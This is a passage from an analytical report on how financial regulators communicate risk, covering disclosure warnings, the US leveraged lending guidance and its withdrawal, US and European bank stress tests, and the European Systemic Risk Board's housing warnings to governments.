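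A joint report by ASIC and the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets, *Disclosure: Why it shouldn't be the default* (2019), is much more pessimistic about using information to protect customers. The two regulators collected cases in which required disclosures had failed to help customers or had backfired. They argued that disclosures compete for people's attention, cannot make a complicated product simple, and affect different people differently. Firms can also undermine disclosures in how they design and sell products.

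Advertisements for consumer credit in the Netherlands must carry a warning to watch out because borrowing money costs money. The Dutch regulator tested the warning and found no measurable effect on borrowing. The warning is true of practically every loan and does not indicate what a particular loan will cost.

The review and the payday experiment conflict less than they seem to. The regulators were looking for failures, so their review cannot show how often disclosure fails. Bertrand and Morse tried three carefully designed presentations and got a clear effect from only one, which supports the regulators' point that authorities should test a disclosure before relying on it.

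### Personal consequences at the moment of choice

The designs can be compared by whether the text stated a personal consequence for the reader and whether the reader saw it when they had a decision to make.

| Text | Personal consequence? | At the moment of choice? | Effect on behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| German central bank warning | No, it concerned the financial system | Yes, but within a survey | Less risky choices in the survey |
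| CFD loss figure | Partly, since it gave other clients' results | Near the opening of an account | Nobody has separated it from that of leverage limits |
| FCA warnings and decision points | Partly, since they explained possible losses | Yes, in a simulated purchase | Fewer people declared themselves eligible; no data on money invested |
| Payday fees in dollars | Yes | Before the next loan decision | About 11 percent less borrowing |
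| Payday annual rates | No, a general rate | Before the next loan decision | No reliable reduction |
| Dutch line on credit advertisements | No | Usually earlier | None measurable |

The results in the table favor warnings about personal consequences, but most of the rows differ in many ways besides wording and timing. Only the payday envelope experiment changed the wording while holding the timing constant. The evidence for personal wording therefore depends heavily on one field experiment with one lender. The evidence for good timing is even weaker, because none of these studies gave people the same text at two different times.

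The envelope about typical borrowers is the one most similar to the CFD loss figure, because both show people how things turned out for others like them. This approach worked less well on the envelopes than stating what the reader would pay, which is a reason to expect only a modest effect from the loss figure.

The German result shows that a general warning can also change people's choices. But the survey participants were shown the warning and then immediately had to make a decision. A published report isn't put in front of people this way, and its readers may be months away from their next decision about a loan or an investment.

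A central bank worried about household debt could try to reach borrowers while they are deciding by having lenders include its warning in the loan offer. For example, the offer for a €200,000 interest-only mortgage could state that a rise in the interest rate from 2 to 5 percent would increase the monthly payment from about €333 to €833. Borrowers would then see the effect on their own loan before signing.

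It is harder to change a bank's behavior by telling it how its choices will affect it. In the two-bank example from the Northern Rock section, pulling back alone was the less profitable choice, so an accurate warning would give a bank even less reason to do it.

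## United States guidance to banks on loans to indebted companies

Bank supervisors can change that calculation by imposing consequences on a bank that carries on. Three American agencies tried this in March 2013 with leveraged lending, meaning loans to companies that already have heavy debt or will have it after borrowing. They issued supervisory guidance, which states what a regulator expects from banks but lacks the formal force of a rule. The largest banks eventually cut back, but only after a second document and some pointed examinations, and other lenders then took over part of the business.

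The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises some state-chartered banks and the companies that own banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, supervises other state-chartered banks. All three send examiners into banks and can act against practices they judge unsafe. None of them supervises the investment funds that also lend to indebted companies.

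### Why the loans worried regulators

A leveraged loan often pays for a buyout, in which an investor buys a company largely with borrowed money that the company must repay. Lenders compare the debt with the company's earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA), a rough measure of the cash the business produces in a year.

Suppose a company earns $100 million a year on this measure and owes $600 million at 8 percent interest. In the first year it pays $48 million in interest and has $52 million left. Repaying half of the debt over seven years takes about $43 million a year, so about $9 million remains for taxes and new equipment. If earnings fall by a fifth, the company has only $32 million after interest and cannot make the repayments. If it owed $400 million instead, it would have $48 million after interest even with the lower earnings, and would need about $29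 million a year to repay half.

Lending to indebted companies shrank during the financial crisis but had been growing again since 2009, according to the press release *Agencies Issue Updated Leveraged Lending Guidance* (Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC, 2013). Terms had also loosened. Many loans had no meaningful maintenance covenants. These are a borrower's promises to stay within limits, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings, and they let the lender step in before the borrower misses a payment. Some riskier debt let the company add interest to what it owed instead of paying it in cash. *Did the Supervisory Guidance on Leveraged Lending Work?* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2016), a post on the New York Fed's blog, reports that the agencies pointed to several similarities with the mortgage market before the crisis, including fast growth, more unregulated investors and weaker lending standards.

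Banks sell many of these loans to other investors, so a bank can earn a fee for arranging a loan and pass any losses on to the buyers. But if buyers lose interest before the sale, the bank can be left holding the loan. The OCC recalled that many banks had large amounts of risky loan commitments waiting to be sold when this happened. The agencies therefore applied the guidance to loans that a bank intended to sell as well as those it would keep.

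### A number without a clear consequence

In the *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC), the agencies asked banks to write lending standards, limit how much leveraged debt they arranged and held, and run regular stress tests. The standards were to consider whether a borrower could repay all of its senior secured debt, or a significant portion of its total debt, over the medium term. The best-known figure comes from a passage on loan agreements, where the agencies wrote that total debt of more than six times EBITDA, after planned asset sales, "raises concerns for most industries". Their notice in the Federal Register (OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, 2013) gave banks until May 21, 2013, to comply.

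The guidance was already far more specific than the Bank of England's report of April 2007. It was addressed to banks that made or bought leveraged loans, and any loan officer could divide a company's debt by its earnings. But a bank considering a loan that would bring a company's debt to 6.5 times its earnings could not tell from the text whether the loan was allowed, which industries were exceptions, or what an examiner would do. The agencies came closest to a threat when they wrote that poor risk management at a bank with a lot of leveraged lending "could contribute to" a finding of unsafe and unsound practices.

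They also left each bank to define a leveraged loan for itself. They gave examples of common definitions, such as total debt above four times EBITDA or senior debt (which is repaid first) above three times EBITDA. Two banks could therefore classify the same loan differently.

### What changed in November 2014

On November 7, 2014, the agencies clarified the guidance by publishing answers to frequently asked questions. Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after this clarification. The share of speculative-grade term loans (fixed-term loans to companies with low credit ratings) at regulated banks also fell notably only after the clarification. The guidance therefore had little measurable effect for about twenty months, even though it was clearly addressed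 and included a number.

Comparing groups of lenders helps to rule out other explanations. If companies had stopped wanting these loans, lending by nonbanks (investment funds and other lenders without a bank's license) should have fallen too. Instead, business moved to them. But because of that shift, comparing banks with nonbanks overstates the size of the effect. Suppose banks and nonbanks each make 100 loans a year, and the guidance moves 20 from banks to nonbanks. Banks now make 80 and nonbanks make 120, a gap of 40 loans, which is twice the number that moved.

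All the banks received the same text, so its wording alone cannot explain why the large, closely supervised ones responded most. Closer supervision is a natural explanation, but the large banks may also have had more of this business to cut, since the agencies expected that the guidance would not affect most community banks.

Even after the clarification, neither document defined leveraged lending, according to *Hogan Lovells Discusses U.S. Regulators' Continued Focus on Leveraged Lending* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015). The law firm White & Case explains in *Migration of corporate lending from banks to private credit* that a bank making a loan that failed the standards in the two documents risked criticism from examiners and possibly a lower examination rating. This applied even to loans the bank made only to sell.

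Meanwhile, examiners had been criticizing individual banks. According to a law firm's note about the clarification on the legal website Mondaq, confidential criticism of banks' lending standards received wide press coverage and made the guidance a leading topic in deal committees and boardrooms. The LSTA, the loan industry's trade body, says "some publicized punishments" in 2014 persuaded bankers to conform more strictly. The agencies released the clarification with the results of that year's review of large loans shared among several lenders.

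This could change a bank's decision without changing its opinion of the borrower. Suppose, using invented figures, that a bank would earn $12 million from arranging a loan at 6.5 times the borrower's earnings, and that trouble with its examiners would cost it $50 million. If the bank puts the chance of trouble at 10 percent, the expected cost is $5 million and it makes the loan. At 30 percent, the expected cost is $15 million and it declines. The break-even point is 24 percent. Either clearer text or visible punishments could raise the bank's estimate above that.

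The private criticism and the clarification came so close together that the timing cannot show which mattered more. According to Mondaq's note, when the clarification appeared, banks were already saying that they had pulled back from some deals. If so, the criticism had begun to work before the clarification came out, although this is weak evidence because it rests on bankers' remarks rather than measurement.

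The case is fairly good evidence that giving a warning an addressee and a number is not enough to change behavior when nobody expects a follow-up. The number may still have been useful, because an examiner who objects to a loan at 6.5 times earnings can point to a published figure, which is harder for a bank to dispute than a general call for prudence. The letters that British MPs proposed after Northern Rock would have had an addressee and a follow-up, but not necessarily a number.

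A numerical threshold also encourages people to work around it. Debt of $630 million is 6.3 times earnings of $100 million. If the bank agrees to count $10 million of expected cost savings as earnings, the ratio falls to 5.7, though the company owes the same amount. A general threshold can cover sound borrowers, too. When the OCC and the FDIC later reviewed the guidance, they said it had unintentionally covered some loans to investment-grade companies, which have good credit ratings.

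### Lending by firms outside the guidance

The bankers in Mondaq's note also said that unregulated funds were doing many of the deals the banks had turned down. Kim and colleagues confirm that leveraged lending moved to nonbanks. Guidance can solve the problem in the earlier two-bank example by making both banks hold back, but if the rival is a fund that the supervisor cannot reach, the fund takes the business the bank gives up.

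Some of the risk may have returned to banks through their loans to nonbanks. Kim and colleagues found that nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, "possibly" to finance their growing leveraged lending. The link is uncertain because a nonbank that borrows more while lending more may be using the borrowed money for something else.

Banks' leveraged lending could fall sharply while the total risk stays the same. In an invented example, banks initially lend $10 billion to heavily indebted companies. After the guidance, they lend $4 billion, and funds lend the other $6 billion. The funds raise $2 billion of that from their own investors and borrow $4 billion from banks. If the companies' loans lose value, the funds' investors bear the funds' losses before the banks do.

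| $ billion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Banks' loans to indebted companies | 10 | 4 |
| Funds' loans to indebted companies | 0 | 6 |
| Banks' loans to the funds | 0 | 4 |
| **If the companies' loans lose 20 percent** | | |
| Total losses | 2 | 2 |
| Banks' share of those losses | 2 | 0.8 |
| **If the companies' loans lose 40 percent** | | |
| Total losses | 4 | 4 |
| Banks' share of those losses | 4 | 2 |

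A supervisor who counted only direct loans would report that the banks' exposure had fallen by 60 percent. If loans to the funds are included, it has fallen by 20 percent, from $10 billion to $8 billion. The companies owe as much as before, and in a recession their lenders would lose the same amount in total.

The banks are still safer in this example, because the funds' investors now absorb part of the losses. That is a benefit if those investors can afford it and the funds do not have to sell in a hurry. Suppose the loans lose 20 percent of their value, leaving the funds with loans worth $4.8 billion, and the banks then refuse to renew their $4 billion of lending to the funds. If the funds have to sell at a further discount of 15 percent, they receive $4.08 billion. This barely covers what they owe the banks, so their investors lose almost everything, and the low sale prices could alarm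 other lenders. The funds are then in much the same position as the bank in the first section that could not renew its three-month loans.

Kim and colleagues did not find that nonbanks used laxer lending policies than banks, so the migration may not have made the loans themselves riskier. Its main drawback was probably that supervisors could see and influence less of the market. It is hard to say whether the financial system as a whole became safer, since that depends on how much the funds borrowed, on what terms, and who their investors were.

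The agencies had foreseen part of this problem, and in the 2013 guidance they asked banks to count indirect exposure, including loans to intermediaries that held leveraged loans. But the six-times figure applied to a company's debt, and there was no equally memorable figure for a loan to a fund. A bank could refuse to lend to a company with debt of seven times earnings, then lend to a fund that made the loan instead. To an examiner, the bank's loan to the fund would look quite different from the loan it had refused.

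### A rule that was not binding

The agencies had called the document guidance, so they had not sent it to Congress. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires federal agencies to submit each new rule to both houses of Congress before it can take effect, and gives lawmakers a fast procedure for overturning it. In 2017 Senator Pat Toomey asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the agencies should have submitted the guidance.

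The agencies answered that the guidance only explained how they would use their discretion and set no legally binding standard. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (GAO, 2017), the GAO's general counsel accepted that description but concluded on October 19, 2017, that the guidance was still a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act's definition of a rule includes any agency statement of general applicability and future effect that is designed to "implement, interpret, or prescribe law or policy", so it covers non-binding statements of policy.

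*GAO ruling puts leveraged lending guidance in GOP crosshairs* (American Banker) reported that the decision gave Congress a window to repeal the guidance. *The Congressional Review Act* (Brannon and Carey, 2024) explains that Congress has treated the publication of such an opinion in its official record as if the agency had submitted the rule. Congress first overturned another agency's action this way in 2018, but it did not overturn the leveraged lending guidance.

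The decision still weakened the guidance, because the agencies had defended it by stressing how little force it had. Banks had changed their lending when they expected examiners to punish them, and now the GAO had stated in writing that the guidance did not determine the outcome of any examination. In early 2018 Joseph Otting, the head of the OCC, said that "Guidance is guidance". Later that year the banking agencies said jointly that supervisory guidance does not have the force of law and that they do not take enforcement action based on it.

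How far examiners retreated is disputed. In November 2025, members of the House Financial Services Committee wrote to the agencies that examiners had kept enforcing the guidance even after the GAO's decision, according to *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (Mayer Brown, 2025), a law firm's summary. The lawmakers wanted the guidance withdrawn, so they had a reason to stress its continuing burden. A study of bank lending after 2018 could help settle the question. If the threat of examination had been holding large banks back and then faded, those banks should have returned to deals with debt above six times earnings.

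### Withdrawal by two of the three agencies

The OCC and FDIC (2025) rescinded the guidance and the clarification on December 5, 2025. They called both "overly restrictive" and said the documents had caused a significant drop in banks' share of leveraged lending and pushed the business beyond the reach of regulation. They also cited their failure to submit the guidance to Congress.

The research supports the claim that the guidance pushed lending toward nonbanks, but the two agencies did not estimate how much of the shift it caused. Nonbank lending could also have grown because banks faced stricter capital rules or because investors wanted higher returns. And if examiners did largely stop enforcing the guidance in 2018, it is a weak explanation for later growth.

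The OCC and the FDIC replaced the guidance with eight general principles. Each bank should still define a leveraged loan, set a limit on the risk it will take, and consider whether the borrower can reduce its debt over a reasonable period. It should also track indirect exposures. Examiners will continue to review banks' lending standards and risk ratings, but they no longer have a published figure for debt relative to earnings to point to. The two agencies promised to seek public comment before issuing any further guidance.

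White & Case noted in *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance* that the Federal Reserve had taken no action to rescind the guidance. In July 2026 the Federal Reserve's letter sending the guidance to the banks it supervises, *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2013), was still on its website without a notice of withdrawal. A national bank can therefore be free of the six-times figure while its parent company is formally still subject to it. Part of the guidance has lost its force even at the Federal Reserve. The agencies had urged banks to consider the damage that bad loans could do to their reputations, but in June 2025 the Federal Reserve removed reputational risk from its examinations.

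Supervision has since narrowed in other ways. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and limited how far back they may look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Experts cited in *Proposed bank capital rules could deepen private credit ties* (Volkova, 2026) say new capital proposals could make it more attractive for banks to finance nonbank lenders or hold related assets.

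Officials draw different lessons for bank rules from the growth of private credit, which is lending to companies by nonbanks. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has pointed to this trillion-dollar market as a sign that regulators have overburdened banks, according to Banking Dive. Martin Gruenberg, a former chair of the FDIC, has noted that some private credit firms are highly indebted and closely connected to banks. Both could be right, since strict rules for banks can send business to nonbanks that then borrow from banks.

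Members of the House Financial Services Committee questioned regulators about this bank lending in June 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Lawmakers press bank regulators on private credit risks*). Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, said in October that private credit did not seem to pose additional risks to the financial system for now, but that officials needed more information about the opaque market (Volkova, 2026, *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*).

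## Bank stress tests in the United States and Europe

The leveraged lending guidance set the same threshold for every bank. A stress test can produce a separate figure for each one, such as how many billions of dollars it must raise, and since 2009 American and European authorities have published such figures with the banks' names attached. Central banks usually avoid doing this for fear of starting a run. In the United States, shares in the banks that fell short went up. Two European banks that passed needed a rescue four months later.

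### From a downturn to a shortfall

Consider an invented bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts safer assets at only part of their value. It has $5 billion of common equity, which belongs to ordinary shareholders and absorbs losses first. Supervisors imagine a two-year recession, apply a loss rate to each type of loan, and estimate what the bank would still earn. Leaving out tax and dividends, the calculation is:

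| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Common equity at the start | 5 |
| Losses over two years | −8 |
| Earnings before those losses, after adding to reserves | +5 |
| Common equity at the end | 2 |
| Required: 4 percent of risk-weighted assets | 4 |
| **Shortfall** | **2** |

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If losses were $6 billion instead of $8 billion, the bank would end with $4 billion and have no shortfall.

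The definition of capital matters just as much. Suppose the bank also has $4 billion of preferred shares, which pay a set dividend and count toward a broader measure, Tier 1 capital. It would then end the recession with $6 billion of Tier 1 capital, or 6 percent of its risk-weighted assets. A supervisor who required 6 percent in Tier 1 capital would pass the bank, while one who required 4 percent in common equity would tell it to raise $2 billion. American supervisors applied both requirements in 2009, but European supervisors applied only the Tier 1 requirement in 2010.

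### The American test of 2009

The US authorities announced their test in February 2009, during a banking panic. It covered the 19 largest bank holding companies, which held about two thirds of the banking system's assets. In the harsher of two scenarios, the economy shrank by 3.3 percent in 2009, house prices fell by another 22 percent and unemployment rose to 8.9 percent. Few financial stability reports are as explicit about how likely a scenario is as the US authorities were. They gave this one a rough probability of 10 percent judging by house prices and 15 percent judging by growth and unemployment (ECB 2010).

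Banks estimated their own losses, starting from ranges that supervisors gave them, such as 18 to 20 percent for credit cards. Supervisors then challenged the estimates and made their own. The Federal Reserve published the results for each bank on May 7 in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). The banks' combined losses could reach $600 billion over two years. The projected loss rate on loans, 9.1 percent, was higher than in the worst years of the 1930s.

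Ten of the 19 banks fell short. Their combined shortfall was $185 billion at the end of 2008, but asset sales, share exchanges and good first-quarter earnings had cut it to $75 billion by the time the results were published. Most of the drop came from Citigroup, whose shortfall fell from $92.6 billion to $5.5 billion, largely because it was exchanging preferred shares for common ones, which improves the quality of a bank's capital without bringing in new money. Bank of America had the largest remaining shortfall, $33.9 billion, and PNC the smallest, $0.6 billion.

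The ten banks had 30 days to submit a plan and until early November to carry it out. Supervisors encouraged them to raise private money first, but a bank could also apply to the Treasury for capital that would convert into common equity if needed. According to *Banking's Final Exam*, the Treasury had more than $200 billion left for this purpose, well over twice the total shortfall. In November the Federal Reserve (2009) reported that the ten had added more than $77 billion of common equity. GMAC, a car lender that had to raise $11.5 billion, ended up depending on public money.

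Unlike Northern Rock's board, these banks had an exact amount to raise, a deadline and supervisors who kept pressing them to meet it. Their response is therefore good evidence that such a demand works, but it is little help in judging whether the bankers agreed with the estimates.

### What moved American bank shares

Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, measured abnormal returns over the three days around each of four events. They compared nine banks that turned out to have a shortfall with nine that did not, leaving out GMAC because it had no listed shares. In each pair of figures below, the first weights all banks equally and the second gives larger banks more weight.

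| Event in 2009 | Banks with a shortfall | Banks without one |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement of the test, February 9–11 | −1.2% / +1.2% | −1.3% / −0.4% |
| Clarification of its consequences, February 23–25 | +24.6% / +16.8% | +1.9% / −0.1% |
| Paper on methods, April 23–27 | −3.9% / +2.4% | +3.2% / +0.5% |
| Results, May 6–8 | +12.8% / +10.1% | +3.1% / −2.2% |

Investors' largest reaction came ten weeks before the results were published. On February 24, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke indicated to Congress that the government would not use the test as grounds for nationalizing banks. The next day the Treasury published its terms for supplying capital. Only the banks later found to have a capital shortfall gained much, so investors must already have had a good idea which ones they were.

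The cost of insuring against default by those banks also fell by 0.29 to 0.45 percentage points relative to the other banks. Peristiani and colleagues reason that the Treasury's terms mattered mainly to shareholders, while nationalization also worried lenders, so Bernanke's remarks probably explain at least part of the reaction.

Bank stocks rose again in May, even though supervisors announced that the banks were short of capital. The total shortfall was $75 billion, while analysts had expected $100 billion to $200 billion. After allowing for the shortfall investors probably expected at each bank, Peristiani and colleagues found that banks with larger announced shortfalls had worse returns. *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* (Morgan, 2011), a summary for the New York Fed's blog, concludes that investors had already worked out which banks had shortfalls but learned something from the amounts.

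The percentages in the table may be too large. The economists estimated normal returns from the year before the crisis, and by 2009 the weakest banks' shares were probably swinging much more widely. If a share that used to move 1.2 times as much as the index now moved three times as much, a 5 percent rise in the index would produce an abnormal return of 9 percent without any news about the test. The same error could produce large abnormal returns for the same banks in both February and May. That would weaken the finding about unexpected shortfalls, because the economists used the February returns to estimate what investors expected in May. With only 18 banks, there is little data to check whether this happened.

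### The European test of 2010

European supervisors published their own bank-by-bank results on July 23, 2010, when investors were worried about the debts of Greece and several other governments. *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (CEBS, 2010), from the committee that coordinated the work, covers 91 banks in 20 countries. Together, these banks held 65 percent of the EU's banking assets. Seven banks failed the test, with a combined capital shortfall of €3.5 billion. They were five Spanish savings banks, Hypo Real Estate in Germany and the Agricultural Bank of Greece.

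That shortfall was about 0.01 percent of the tested banks' assets, compared with about 0.75 percent in the American test, some sixty times as much. European banks might have been healthier, and they had already received about €170 billion of government capital, but the test was also lenient on the risk that worried investors most.

A bank's trading book contains bonds it expects to sell soon, and its banking book contains those it plans to hold. The supervisors reduced the value of Greek government bonds by 23.1 percent, Irish ones by 12.8 percent and German ones by 4.7 percent, but only in the trading book. *EU bank stress tests* (BIS, 2010), a note by the Bank for International Settlements, reports that banks held the vast majority of their government bonds in the banking book. If a bank held €10 billion of Greek bonds, with €1 billion of them in the trading book, it would lose €231 million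 in this part of the test. It would lose €2.31 billion if the same cut applied to all of its Greek bonds.

The supervisors also assumed in the tests that no government would default. Vítor Constâncio, the ECB's vice-president, said that considering a default would have been "self-contradictory", according to The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests*. European governments had committed to preventing one, so publishing an estimate of its cost might have suggested that officials expected it to happen. The reason is understandable, but excluding a default left investors' main question unanswered.

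### The Irish banks that passed

Bank of Ireland passed the 2010 EU stress test with €933 million to spare and Allied Irish Banks with €352 million, according to The Irish Times' *Bank shares rise on stress tests*. Ireland's central bank said their existing plans to raise capital were sufficient at that stage. By late November, both banks were waiting for EU and International Monetary Fund bailouts, the Mail & Guardian reported in *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank's stress test* (2010). The Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011) notes that both turned out to need significant additional capital, most of which the Irish government provided.

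A bank can pass a fair test and still fail if conditions are worse than the scenario. But the EU economy grew in 2010, so these banks got into trouble without the Europe-wide recession that the supervisors had assumed. The supervisors had not directly tested whether banks could run out of cash, which had also gone untested at Northern Rock. This omission cannot fully explain the outcome, because the Irish banks also proved to be short of capital.

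The initial market reaction to the results was positive. On the next trading day, European bank shares rose by 2 percent, and insurance against the banks' default became 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points cheaper. Shares in the two Irish banks rose by nearly 4 percent. The BIS reports that investors welcomed the data on each bank's government bonds, even though critics thought the test too easy. Anyone could use those data to repeat the calculation with a larger cut to the bonds' value. The early gains may therefore reflect the data as much as the banks' passing results. Prices kept rising in the following weeks, partly for other reasons such as good earnings and news about capital rules.

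### A stricter test in 2011

The committee's successor, the European Banking Authority, published a new test of 90 banks in July 2011. It required core capital, which excludes most preferred shares and similar instruments, of 5 percent of risk-weighted assets. Banks now also had to set money aside for possible losses on government bonds in the banking book (*2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report*, European Banking Authority, 2011). For bonds with the lowest rating short of default, the Authority suggested assuming a 36 percent chance of default and a 40 percent loss if it happened, so a bank would set aside about 15 percent of their value. Across all the banks, provisions for government debt came to only €11.5 billion.

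Twenty banks would have failed on their end-2010 balance sheets, with a total shortfall of about €27 billion. But the Authority let banks count capital they raised by the end of April, and they raised about €50 billion. Only eight banks then failed, with a total shortfall of €2.5 billion. Some banks probably raised capital to pass, so the final shortfall may understate the test's effect. But banks also faced tougher capital rules, so the full €50 billion cannot be attributed to the test.

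The Authority released about 3,400 data points for each bank (Petrella and Resti, 2013, *Supervisors as information producers*). Petrella and Resti find that investors could not anticipate the results and that the test gave them valuable information. Yet bank shares fell, so useful information does not necessarily reassure investors. *How Did Markets React to Stress Tests?* (Candelon and Sy, 2015) compared American and EU-wide tests from 2009 to 2013 and found that this was the only EU-wide test with a significant negative reaction.

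### Scenarios and results at the Bank of England

If investors can work out stress test results from the scenario, they may react before the results are published. In *The "question" or the "answer"?*, Chavaz, Chiu and Stoja (2015) examined the Bank of England's 2014 and 2015 scenarios and its 2014 results. Bank shares rose after both scenarios were published but showed no clear reaction to the results.

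The economists also compared how strongly each bank's shares moved with the market in the two months before and after each publication. After the 2014 scenario, a British housing crash, this sensitivity rose most at banks that lent mainly in Britain, such as Lloyds. After the 2015 scenario, a sharp slowdown in China, it rose most at HSBC and Standard Chartered, which did much of their business in Asia. The pattern is consistent with investors working out which banks would suffer. But three publications are far too few to establish a rule, as Chavaz and colleagues stress, and other news over the four months could have moved the same shares. Also, none of the 2014 results was especially bad.

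The American evidence only partly fits this. Investors in 2009 had also identified the weak banks in advance but still reacted to the amounts in May, perhaps because they trusted banks' published accounts less during the panic.

### Detail, severity and money

Three differences could explain why the American test calmed investors and the European ones did not do so for long. The American authorities may have published more about each bank, assumed a more believable downturn, or had more money ready for banks that fell short.

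The evidence is clearest that detail alone does not explain how well a stress test is received. Europe also published results for named banks in 2010, along with their holdings of government bonds, and in 2011 it released thousands of figures per bank to a worse reception. Detail may still be necessary. *Stress testing programs and credit risk opacity of banks*, which covers tests from 2009 to 2019, found that rating agencies disagreed less about banks' credit risk after American results came out.

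The severity of the tests is harder to judge. Unemployment in 2009 averaged 9.3 percent, slightly more than American supervisors had assumed, so their scenario was not extreme in every respect. But they assumed very high loan losses, and more than half of the banks fell short of the required capital. European supervisors left out the event investors feared most, and after the Irish rescues, passing their test looked worthless.

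The best evidence that money mattered is the jump in American bank shares in February 2009. Supervisors had not yet published any estimate of losses, so investors were apparently responding to what would happen to banks that fell short. Shares in the next fifty largest banks, which were outside the test, showed no such jump. But the promise not to nationalize banks came in the same three days as the Treasury's terms, and the agencies also answered questions about the test, so it is unknown how much of the jump was due to the money.

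In Europe, money for failing banks came mainly from national governments. The BIS notes that some had rescue funds in place and others said money was available if needed. Such a promise does little to reassure investors who doubt the government's own finances. Ireland, for example, needed a bailout itself.

Severe tests also tend to have money behind them. Officials who can cover a $200 billion shortfall are freer to look for one, while those without funds risk revealing a problem they cannot fix. Ireland's own test in March 2011 went much further than the EU's, according to The Irish Times' *Irish banks pass tests but markets unlikely to be moved*, but by then Ireland had international loans behind it. Separating the effect of severity from that of money would require a severe test without money behind it or a mild one with plenty. The 2011 European test comes closest to the first, since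 supervisors made it stricter without a common fund for failing banks, and shares fell. But the debt crisis had worsened in the meantime, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Candelon and Sy raise another possibility, that how authorities govern a test can matter more than its pass mark or how much data they publish. In the American test, three federal agencies jointly examined all the banks. In Europe, national supervisors checked their own countries' banks, and some may have been reluctant to fail them.

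Later results suggest that the gains of 2009 were unusual. Ahnert, Vogt and colleagues studied twelve American and European tests from 2010 to 2018 in *Regulatory Stress Testing and Bank Performance* (2020). They found that share prices rose for banks that passed and fell sharply for those that failed. An authority that publishes a bad result for a named bank should therefore not expect the bank's shares to rise.

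### Preparing for the test

One objection to publishing results is that banks may tailor themselves to the test instead of becoming safer. Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra weigh the costs and benefits of disclosure in a paper reprinted in the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Capital Study Report* (2014). An institute that publishes results for a named AI model faces the same objection.

A hypothetical bank has $50 billion of mortgages and $50 billion of shipping loans. Supervisors assume losses of 8 percent on mortgages and 4 percent on shipping, so the bank loses $6 billion in the test. If it moves $10 billion from mortgages to shipping, it loses only $5.6 billion and looks safer. But if shipping then collapses and a fifth of those loans go bad with nothing recovered, the bank loses $12 billion on them, up from the $10 billion it would have lost without the move. Other banks face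 the same test and may make the same move, which would make the risk systemic.

Banks can also make their estimates look better without changing their loans. In 2011 some European banks assumed that higher interest rates would raise what they earned from customers without raising their own borrowing costs as much. The European Banking Authority responded by capping the interest income they could project at its 2010 level.

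Supervisors can make it harder for banks to tailor their portfolios to the test by changing the scenario, as the Bank of England did when it moved from a British housing crash to a Chinese slowdown. A bank that had swapped British mortgages for Asian loans after the first test would have looked worse in the second. Keeping results secret would not remove the incentive to tailor, because a bank may still have to raise capital if it fails. Publishing them adds to the incentive because investors also punish a failure.

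Secrecy would also protect lenient supervisors. Chavaz and colleagues argue that the public can hold regulators to account only if it sees both the scenario and the results. Critics could identify the gap in the 2010 European test because supervisors had published how they treated government bonds. Supervisors partly closed that gap the following year.

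## European warnings to governments about housing risk

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors the whole financial system of the European Union. Its members include central banks and supervisors, but it cannot set rules. It has tried to persuade governments to limit the size of mortgages, because such limits often depend on a minister's consent or a new law, and nobody in Europe can order a government to adopt them. Supervisors have more power over banks, since they can order a bank that fails a stress test to raise capital.

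The ESRB can issue warnings and recommendations. In a warning, it describes a risk, but the addressee does not have to take any particular measure. In a recommendation, it asks for specific measures by a deadline. Neither is legally binding, but a government that receives a recommendation must tell the ESRB and the main EU institutions what it has done, or give adequate reasons for doing nothing.

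### From warning to recommendation

In November 2016 the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) published warnings about medium-term vulnerabilities in residential real estate to the relevant ministers in Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom (*European Systemic Risk Board Issues Eight Warnings on Medium-Term Residential Real Estate*, 2016). In most of these countries, the vulnerabilities came from high household debt combined with house price trends.

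In September 2019 the ESRB published recommendations to six of the eight countries it had already warned, all but Austria and the United Kingdom. It also issued first warnings to Czechia, France, Germany, Iceland and Norway. In February 2022 it published recommendations to Austria and Germany and new warnings to Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary, Liechtenstein and Slovakia. Of the 13 countries it warned in the first two rounds, eight later received a recommendation, so the ESRB was usually not satisfied with how governments responded to its warnings. The ESRB noted that Czechia, one of the exceptions, had adopted a legal framework for limits on mortgage borrowers after its 2019 warning.

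Governments knew about the recommendations before the public did. The ESRB (2019) informed the Dutch finance minister by confidential letter on July 10, more than two months before publication. This gave ministers time to prepare an answer, but it makes it harder to tell whether a recommendation prompted a government's announcement.

### Limits on borrowers, capital for banks

The ESRB mostly asked for limits on borrowers and capital requirements for banks. The limits cap the size of a mortgage relative to the home's value, or the monthly payments relative to income. The capital requirements make banks hold more capital against losses, without directly limiting how much people can borrow. The ESRB also asked several countries to review taxes and housing policies that encourage debt.

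Two ESRB compliance reports cover all eight countries that received recommendations. *Country-specific Recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board of 27 June 2019* (2023) covers the first six, and *Country-specific Recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board of 2 December 2021* (2024) covers Austria and Germany.

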